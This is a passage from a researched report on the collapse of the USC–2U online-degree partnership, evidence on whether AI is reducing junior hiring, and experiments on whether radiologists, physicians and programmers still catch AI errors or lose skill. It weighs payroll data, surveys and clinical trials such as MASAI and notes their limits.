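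Faculty noticed that many new students struggled with graduate work, and complained to the provost and other administrators. One professor told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that faculty would reject applicants "who would end up in the program anyhow". As at Pierce College, the people with power to act were slow to respond to what teachers reported. In February 2018 the dean told faculty that the school had an estimated surplus of over $2 million. After she left, a review found that the school had run at a loss for at least two years. The school then largely eliminated its part-time teaching posts and gave professors heavier course loads. A university committee recommended laying off up to 45% of the non-teaching staff. 2U denied that it had contributed to the crisis, and USC described the causes as much broader than the contract.

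Leaving the contract was expensive. People familiar with it described a "poison tail", under which USC would owe 2U its share of revenue for two years after cancelling. A university that cancels under such terms has to pay its own staff to take over the work while still paying the contractor. 2U defended the terms as a fair return on its investment and a way to ensure that students it had recruited got the services they were promised.

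In November 2023, USC and 2U agreed to end most of their joint programs over 15 months. 2U's chief executive told investors that the company would receive about $40 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *USC cuts ties to controversial online degree company 2U* (2023). NYU's *The long steep fall of an online education giant*, quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that the payment covered 2U's share of tuition from students it had already recruited.

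USC could leave 2U partly because it had never outsourced everything. Its engineering school had taught students at a distance for about 50 years. When the central administration urged the school to join 2U in 2011, it refused and compared the company's terms in detail with its own costs. Other USC staff had also built online programs without 2U, and the technology had become cheaper to buy. A college that had handed all its online work to one company would have had no such staff, and nobody with the experience to judge whether the company's price was fair.

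The move gave USC control of its programs but did not necessarily restore secure faculty jobs. Moore says that Bovard College, which USC founded in 2015 for online master's students, has only part-time faculty, and that the provost's office designed its degrees without much input from the regular faculty. He sees the college as an OPM inside the university. If he is right, USC now keeps the contractor's share of the money but still uses the contractor's staffing model.

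Higher Ed Dive lists nursing among the degrees that USC was to take over after the split. The online nursing master's stopped accepting applications not long afterward, in November 2024, according to the USC Suzanne Dworak-Peck School of Social Work, which gives no reason.

### Who received the savings

The fall in online tuition suggests that colleges competing on price passed some of the savings on to students. USC students received very little for years. *Digital revol(2U)tion*, an article from USC's Rossier education school, notes that the school's online teaching degree had the same tuition as the campus version. The social work school cut its tuition by 25% only in 2022, when it was already in trouble.

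2U had collected at least $166 million from USC by 2018, but it had to pay for marketing, recruiting and technology out of that money. Its shares fell to about $1 when it announced its split with USC, so its investors did not end up with the savings either. Much of the money was probably spent on competing for students, which does not improve the courses.

Georgia Tech's online master's in computer science, which opened in 2014, shows that students can get most of the benefit of moving a degree online. The degree cost about $7,000, less than a sixth of what out-of-state students paid on campus. Goodman, Melkers and Pallais (2019), in *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?*, compared applicants just above and just below an admissions cut-off. They found that most of those admitted would not otherwise have enrolled in any degree program, and estimated that the program would increase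 the number of computer science master's degrees earned nationally by about 7%.

The program had advantages that few others share. It admits students with strong academic records, the group that lost least at DeVry. Computer science assignments are also relatively easy to mark at scale, because markers can check whether the code runs. AT&T helped pay to build the courses, and the university's reputation attracted thousands of students, who shared the remaining cost.

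Georgia Tech still employs large numbers of human teaching assistants, many of them current students or graduates of the program, to grade work and answer questions. In 2016 the computer scientist Ashok Goel added an AI assistant called Jill Watson to the discussion forum of his online course. It posted an answer only when its calculated confidence was at least 97%, and left the other questions to the human assistants. Goel's team had trained it on tens of thousands of posts from earlier terms, including human assistants' answers.

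## Whether AI is replacing expert and entry-level staff

Georgia Tech kept its human teaching assistants when it added an AI one. Whether other employers are doing the same is disputed, partly because people often treat three claims as one: that employers hire fewer juniors, that they dismiss experienced staff, and that they lose the expert capacity to check work. Any of these can be true without the others. Payroll records and résumés provide good evidence about junior hiring, weaker evidence about dismissals, and almost none about the capacity to check work.

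### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known figures come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by a language model. Software development and customer service rank high, while construction and cleaning rank low.

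Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers the exposed occupations had at the start, they now have 89. They would have 110 if they had grown as fast as the other occupations, so the shortfall is 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Nearly half of the shortfall comes from growth in the other occupations, so 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs.

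Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6% at these firms and about 4% in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of mass displacement.

Employers reduced the number of young workers in jobs exposed to AI mainly by hiring fewer of them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones.

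Exposure ratings describe what AI could do, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude models to do. These records show whether people hand a task over to the AI or work on it with the AI. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over, and this link is steadily weaker for older workers. The fall was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most. These are correlations, but we would expect them if AI is doing junior work.

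### Firms that adopted generative AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms instead of occupations. Its data, last revised in May 2026, come from LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements and cover 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. A firm counts as an adopter if it has advertised for at least one person to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These adopters make up under 4% of the firms but account for about 16% of the jobs.

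From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at AI adopters and other firms. It then began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm also shows a drop of about 9%, so a general downturn at the adopters is unlikely to explain it. Here too, the drop came from slower hiring. Fewer juniors left these firms than before, and the firms promoted slightly more of them.

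After 2023, AI adopters' advertisements for junior posts became less likely to list tasks that AI can do, but they did not measurably add tasks that had belonged to seniors. This gives little sign that juniors freed from routine work are starting harder work sooner, as optimists about the training pipeline hope, although advertisements are a poor record of what juniors end up doing.

Junior employment started to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, though they can't test this directly with their data. If this explanation is right and the firms expected too much of AI, some of the hiring could come back. But AI has improved a great deal since early 2023, so the firms may have expected the right change too soon.

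### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Lodefalk (2026) describes a widely shared chart in which American stock prices rise by more than 70% after November 2022 while job openings fall by more than 30%, with AI as the suspected cause. But interest rates had started to rise in March 2022, and higher rates discourage hiring regardless of AI use.

Interest rates explain a general fall in openings better than they explain a gap between occupations. Construction, for example, is sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. Among ADP firms followed since 2018, young workers' employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves that figure almost unchanged, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge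 that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. In a different test, Hosseini and Lichtinger found no evidence that junior employment responds to interest rates differently at firms adopting AI than at other firms.

Over-hiring during the pandemic explains part of the long-run pattern. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30, leaving it about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level. The 19% shortfall is measured from November 2022, when the boom had already unwound. The results also barely change without computer occupations, where over-hiring was most notorious. Still, exposed jobs were losing ground before ChatGPT was released, and the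 cause of that earlier decline may still be present.

Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 18 points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves a gap of 8 points, which could be due to chance. In the set of firms followed only since 2021, the education adjustment alone cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, which could also be due to chance.

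How much this matters depends on why education makes a difference. AI is good at textbook knowledge, so occupations that employ many graduates may be the ones AI can do. Adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's real effect. Alternatively, young graduates may be struggling for unrelated reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, which seems fair. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates which account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up. They do not regard their paper, or any single study, as definitive.

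Remote work is another possible explanation, since beginners are harder to train from a distance. Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job postings, found that it accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as their payroll data allowed and still found a link. They attribute the disagreement to the difference in data.

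### Studies that find little or no effect

Researchers who look at the whole labor market have found much less. Gimbel and co-authors at Yale University's Budget Lab compared how quickly Americans' mix of occupations was changing with how quickly it changed during earlier periods of new technology, and in 2025 reported no discernible disruption since ChatGPT. This is compatible with the payroll results. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in employment among the young workers in those two groups removes at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, which would be hard to see in any national total.

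*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) is a more direct challenge because it identified which workers used AI. The Danish study linked surveys on chatbot use to government records for 11 occupations exposed to AI, including teaching, accounting and software development. It found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of them. Many people can evidently use a tool every day without their jobs changing much, at least for the first two years. But the study mainly concerns people who already had jobs, so it is weaker evidence about graduates who were not hired. It also covers a period before AI could carry out long tasks with little supervision.

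*Canaries in the Coal Mine* itself also contains a reason for doubt. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their payroll data with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The table shows how many percentage points faster or slower young workers' employment grew in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, with the survey's margin of error in brackets.

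| Sector | ADP payrolls | Household survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13 | −2 (−6 to +1) |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 | −21 (−35 to −7) |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 | +25 (+10 to +39) |

The two sources give similar results for private offices, such as banks, consultancies and media companies, but not for schools, hospitals and government. There, the household survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in others. Some of that faster growth may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. Counting respondents without the weights cuts the 25-point gap roughly in half, but growth is still faster in exposed jobs.

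The bottom row is the most relevant to colleges, hospitals and public agencies, and it gives little support to the idea that they had stopped hiring juniors for AI-exposed work by 2024. The payroll gap has widened since then, and the comparison with the survey ends too early to show whether public institutions have followed the banks. The Census Bureau economist Tucker analyzed separate government records by age and industry and found the same general pattern as in the ADP data. Junior hiring has therefore probably fallen in private office work, but it is still uncertain how large the fall is across the whole economy and how much of it AI caused.

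### Whether employers are dismissing experienced staff

The payroll records and résumés do not show experienced workers losing their jobs to AI in large numbers. Their employment in occupations exposed to AI has mostly kept growing. Their base pay has not risen faster than other workers' pay, as it might have if employers already found experts scarce, but base pay excludes bonuses and shares.

In California unemployment insurance claims, Hyman and colleagues found what Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. This differs from the national pattern of low hiring and few layoffs, and could be an early sign of a wider change or specific to California.

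Aggregate figures can also hide the loss of expertise at individual employers. If one hospital dismisses its medical coders and another hires the same number, total payroll employment stays the same, but the first hospital has lost the people who understood its records. A few employers have announced AI-related staff cuts and later reversed them, and the case reports section covers them. The data also use age or job title as a proxy for experience, so a 45-year-old in an exposed occupation may be the only person who can tell when the system is wrong, or may be a new hire.

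### Whether there is still enough expertise to check the work

Nobody collects employment data on checking. The number of experienced workers is growing, but this can't settle whether AI harms expertise, because pessimistic models and the view that AI is harmless both predict healthy senior employment in 2026. In the earlier example of a profession with 100 experts, suppose that employers hire 19% fewer juniors instead of half as many. The number of experts again holds at 100 for eight years, then falls to 94 by year 18 and eventually settles at 81. If hiring fell in 2023 and training takes eight years, the first missing experts would have qualified in about 2031.

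Experts can fall behind even when none of them lose their jobs, because there is more to check. Cao gives two examples. In the open-source software project cURL, AI-generated reports of security flaws made up about 20% of the reports in 2025, while the share of all reports that were valid fell to roughly 5%. The lead maintainer considered ending the cash rewards for reports. Investigators also examined 300 of the 2026 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that at least 50 cited work that doesn't exist. Each of those papers had three to five expert reviewers, who missed the false citations. The 300 may not be typical of all submissions.

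Employers may also lose the expertise they need to oversee AI when it takes over junior work. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defense and aviation in spring 2026. One of them called generative AI "a genius junior engineer" that needs constant validation. Human juniors also need their work checked, but after some years they can check the work themselves. Based on the interviews, Bosch and colleagues list the workforce's long-term capability among eight things an organization should examine before it trusts its AI. With only 18 interviewees, chosen for variety, the study can't show how common the problem is.

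### What is happening in universities

The sector figures above combine colleges with hospitals and government offices, so most of the evidence on universities comes from asking faculty. In December 2026 the AAUP published a report on its April survey of more than 200 full-time and part-time teachers. *Unmanageable Workloads Push Faculty Toward AI Use, Report Finds* (Whitford, 2026) describes several who use AI to fill gaps left by disappearing teaching assistants, graders and administrative staff. One wrote that administrators "hope to cut staff and have AI make up the deficit". The same respondent said librarians had been told to use AI to make up for understaffing, on the understanding that the shortage would become permanent.

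In several of these accounts, employers cut staff before adopting AI. If that order is right, budget cuts eliminated the graders' jobs, and AI made it easier to manage without them. AI could still make a temporary cut permanent, since a dean who sees that the marking gets done has little reason to hire a grader. In the librarians' account, this is openly the plan.

AI sometimes fills a role that nobody held. A part-time social science teacher whose campus has no human teaching assistants uses Claude as one. The teacher keeps the final say over the content and thinks the course design has improved. The college does not appear to have lost anything. At a university that trains doctoral students, the same use might do more harm, because teaching assistant jobs help pay for and train future professors.

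The AAUP's survey includes a tenure-track teacher in science or engineering who uses AI "for everything", including grading papers. A teacher who doesn't read the papers may miss what the class has misunderstood. Of everything in the survey, this case comes closest to a loss of checking capacity. The teacher is still employed and presumably still an expert, so payroll records would not show the change.

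AI also gives faculty more to check. The AAUP's report lists higher workloads among the effects of AI that faculty complain about. Ulises Mejias, a communication professor at SUNY Oswego, writes in the AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence as a Threat to Academic Labor* that he resents the extra time he spends looking for AI-written assignments and is no longer sure he can recognize them. The article is an opinion piece by a declared critic of AI, but his doubt is more believable because he is admitting a limit of his own.

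The AAUP's survey can't show how common any of this is, because its answers are qualitative and its sample does not represent even the AAUP's own members. The organization campaigns on faculty working conditions, and people with a grievance are probably more likely to respond. The claim about librarians comes from one person who was describing other people's instructions. The survey does show that some faculty say they are using AI to cover for missing staff.

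Larger surveys give a more mixed picture of how faculty feel about AI. *Results from the 2026 Faculty in the South Survey* (Boedy, 2026) covers a survey also run by AAUP state conferences, which drew 2,763 responses from 13 states and found optimism about AI alongside worsening fears about political interference and the future of the profession. *Ahead of Midterms, Faculty Report Self-Censoring on DEI, Politics* (Whitford, 2026) describes a survey that Inside Higher Ed and Hanover Research emailed to 100,296 faculty members in the autumn of 2026, receiving 1,665 responses. Many respondents said AI had weakened their confidence that students' work was authentic. The stated margin of error of 2.4 points accounts for chance but not for the possibility that the 1.7% who answered differ from everyone else. Part-time teachers off the tenure track made up 8% of respondents, whereas part-timers are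 about half of American faculty, so the survey largely misses the people whose jobs are easiest to cut.

College leaders may not know much more. *From AI Use to Funding Cuts* (Whitford, 2026) reports that about seven in ten provosts, who run a college's academic side, use AI in their work at least once a week, but only one in ten said their institution had a centralized AI strategy. Faculty in the AAUP's survey complained of having little input into technology purchases, according to The EDU Ledger's *Faculty Turn to AI to Offset Staffing Cuts and Growing Workloads* (2026). So at many colleges, individual departments and teachers are probably deciding which work to give to AI. A provost who wanted to know how much human checking had disappeared would have to ask them how many hours they still spend reading students' work.

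## Whether people who work with AI still catch its errors

Experimenters can measure how often people catch AI errors by giving them AI advice that is wrong in known places and counting how often they reject it. This is more direct than measuring the time people spend checking, because a provost who knew how many hours teachers spend reading students' work still would not know how many mistakes they catch.

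### How much experience helps

In 2023, Dratsch and co-authors ran one of the best-known experiments of this kind, with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. Sánchez (2026) describes the design and results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis. The radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked, and saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

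| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, so an employer who only saw the system working properly would have little reason to pay for experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

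These percentages don't carry over directly to hospitals, because the AI in the experiment was wrong 12 times in 40, much more often than real screening systems are, and no patient depended on the experiment's answers. Wrong advice from people can cause the same problem. In another experiment Sánchez describes, physicians did about equally badly whether the same wrong advice seemed to come from an AI system or a human expert.

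Experience gave better protection in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at scans on which the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as normal without the AI's marks, but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal either way. Each of these figures comes from only 30 readings.

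Readers can examine and reject a false mark, but nothing prompts them to look again when the AI overlooks a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The sample is tiny and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the drop is large.

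Experienced programmers also seem to check AI-written code more thoroughly. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports a survey of just over 110 people who program with AI. About half of those with eight or more years' experience said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, compared with only 10% to 13% of those with less experience. Careful readers also reported fewer cases of accepting code that turned out to have a bug, although 99% of all respondents had done so at least once. People may exaggerate how carefully they read, and careless programmers may be more likely to leave the profession before their eighth year.

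### Physicians and language models

A language model usually gives a conclusion and a fluent argument for it. Sánchez suggests that this output is harder to check than a mark on an image, because the physician has to redo most of the reasoning.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial in which 50 physicians were given difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those who could not, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Later results are more favorable to physicians working with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and co-authors in which physicians diagnosed better with an AI opinion than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. But the physicians with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

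Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians multiple-choice questions. Each physician answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with its cited sources and could change the first answer. The results make it possible to see how the physicians improved on the AI's answers and how they made them worse. The last two rows of this table are further calculations from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers.

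| Who chose the answer | Correct, out of 736 |
|---|---|
| Physician alone | 521 (70.8%) |
| Physician after seeing the AI's answer | 608 (82.6%) |
| AI alone | 644 (87.5%) |
| A perfect judge, choosing between the physician's first answer and the AI's | 692 (94.0%) |

Physicians kept their own correct answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong. But they ended up with a wrong answer in 67 cases where the AI was right, mostly because they stuck to their own mistake. Their oversight therefore introduced about twice as many errors as it prevented. This suggests that a human check doesn't always make an AI system safer, though exam questions leave out much of what a physician does, such as examining the patient and deciding what to ask.

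The physicians considered the AI's sources rather than simply deferring to it. When they had the right answer and the AI had a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. A careful overseer should check the sources, but doing so sometimes misled these physicians.

Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT advice on six cases, while the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The second group scored 73%, compared with 85% for the first, a gap of 14 points after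 adjustment. If all the harm fell on the three cases with errors, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether people without the course would have done even worse.

### Whether experienced doctors lose skill

People who oversee AI also need to keep the skills they started with. The most direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and co-authors (2025) studied only examinations done without the software, at four centers in Poland that had introduced it. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

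*The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, presents this as evidence that doctors who routinely used AI did worse without it. The study can't establish that AI caused the drop, because it didn't assign patients at random. Sánchez notes that the season, a longer trend or a change in the kind of patient could explain some of it. If doctors began to use the software mainly on patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what they had measured.

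In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a larger Norwegian trial that found no such loss. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
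|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after losing AI than before getting it. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds (margin of error 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely among these six doctors.

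The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the software, which did not improve their detection rate. If so, they were unlikely to lose the habit of looking carefully. The trial provides weaker evidence about the inexperienced doctors because some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

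Hospitals would also have to weigh a loss of the size seen in Poland against what the software adds. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and co-authors, which Sánchez reviews, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that used the software in every examination might find adenomas in many more patients even if its doctors' unaided skill declined. The decline would matter when the software was unavailable or missed something.

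### Skills that people never learn

A doctor whose skill has faded can probably recover some of it with practice, but a beginner who has always worked with AI may never have had the skill and may not know that she lacks it. Before-and-after studies like the ones in Poland and Norway can't detect this, because there is no earlier performance to compare hers with. Researchers have to compare her with similar people who learned without AI.

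*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar code library called Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a random half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research and sells AI coding tools. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. But all 26 people in that group completed both tasks, while four in the other group did not.

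The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that an overseer most needs. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and having to fix them. If they are right, junior staff learn from some of the frustrating work that AI removes.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether people understand code they have just produced with AI. They asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Some had an AI agent that edited their code directly, and the rest had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent's users finished faster and built more accurate games, but did much worse on questions about their own code. Among them, students who knew little about web programming produced code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but understood it less well, so, as with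 the mammograms, readers could not tell from the finished work who had the expertise.

The students then had to add features to their game without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. This may matter to most companies, because few can leave working code unchanged.

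*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of users on the rosters for two elite international competitions. The paper interprets this to mean that contests which forbid AI select people who use it to practice better and exclude people who use it to avoid practicing. The data can't rule out that elite competitors would have improved quickly whatever they did.

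### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

Results within the AI group in Shen and Tamkin's experiment differed greatly, which the average does not show. The researchers used screen recordings to sort 24 of the group's members by how they had worked with the assistant.

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
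| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked it to find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69% on the quiz, slightly more than the programmers who had no AI, and were no slower on average than the other 12. The people who had the AI write everything scored 26 points lower than those who asked only about concepts, but they finished two and a half minutes sooner, so an employer who measures only speed would prefer them.

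These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the AI. Those who asked good questions may have been keener learners and might have scored well without it. To show that the tool's design makes the difference, researchers have to assign each person a version.

Hamsa Bastani and co-authors studied high-school students in Turkey in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Some students practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with an AI tutor that withheld the answer and gave hints prepared with teachers' help, and some without AI. Both AI groups did better during practice than the group without AI. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did about 17% worse than those who had practiced without AI, while the tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm. Both tools used the same model, so how students could use it seems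 to have mattered more than its ability.

In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for AI help more often when asking took less effort, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone. People can also practice checking AI's work. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), instructors gave students AI-written code with deliberate bugs, and the students said they had practiced reading, tracing and repairing it. The exercise is promising for future overseers, but the students' own impressions are weak evidence that they learned to catch errors elsewhere.

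Working programmers may be getting less of this practice. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that with AI they spend less time stepping through code with a debugger, reading documentation and talking through problems with colleagues. They also reported losing track of what their code is supposed to do more often. But they said they find and fix bugs about as much as before, so they still do some checking.

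### Breast screening with about half the readings

The strongest evidence that fewer expert hours can be enough comes from Sweden. In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them.

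*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) reports the readings, recalls and cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and either before the next one is due or within two years of the last. The interval cancer counts come from the Lancet's press text, in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

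| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than those working without it. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 2.4 without AI. The false-positive rate was about 1.5% in both groups.

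Interval cancers are the more important test, because they include the ones that radiologists should have caught. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the AI system if it did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. So the trial rules out a large increase, but it doesn't show that AI lowers the rate, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. ecancer's report nonetheless says that AI "reduces" these diagnoses by 12%.

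The trial also doesn't show how much the additional detection helped women. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, so AI would have caught them earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those would have done more harm than good. None of the trial's published analyses measured deaths or such overdiagnosis. Sensitivity rose from 74% to 81%, but that measure counts a harmless cancer found at screening as a success.

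Jessie Gommers, the first author of the final analysis, says in the Lancet's press text that the trial "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still has to read each mammogram. The trial does not support replacing all radiologists, but AI did replace nearly half of their readings, and a hospital could save money by employing fewer of them. In an earlier study at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists, as did AI with one radiologist, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. Fredrik Strand, the study's senior author, concluded that AI can now "assist and replace radiologist reads".

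MASAI supports reducing the number of readings when the readers are experienced. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the mammography experiment suggests that beginners would be more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. MASAI also used only one AI system in one country. If a hospital reduces readings this way and keeps all its radiologists, each gets about half as much reading practice. If it keeps half of them, it has fewer posts for trainees. The trial followed the women for about two years and did not test how either choice affects the radiologists.

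### Whether people and AI miss the same cases

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that hospitals should measure how much the errors of their clinicians and their AI overlap, because a second reader is useful only if she catches what the first one misses.

By a rough measure based on counts from Chanda and colleagues, the AI was wrong on 9% of the questions that physicians had first answered correctly and 20% of those they had got wrong. Both were wrong in 44 cases, compared with about 27 expected if their errors had been unrelated. The errors probably overlap because some questions are hard for both physicians and AI. The AI was still a useful second opinion, since it correctly answered the other 80% of the questions the physicians had missed.

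In breast screening the overlap seems to be greater. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a screening AI gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. For the previous version, used in MASAI, the figures were 87.1% and 45.0%. The upgrade therefore helped the AI flag more of the cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not more interval cancers. Many interval cancers are not visible at the earlier screening. ecancer quotes an estimate that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of all interval cancers.

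These figures also bear on the earlier worry that an AI checker may miss the same things as the AI it checks. The two versions flagged nearly the same share of interval cancers, and three other AI systems had almost the same overall accuracy on Norwegian screening data. These similar results could mean that the systems missed the same cancers, but systems with equal totals can also miss different ones. A hospital could find out by running two systems on its past cases and counting the cancers that both missed. Until someone publishes such counts, MASAI is evidence for pairing AI with a radiologist but provides little evidence about pairing two AI systems.

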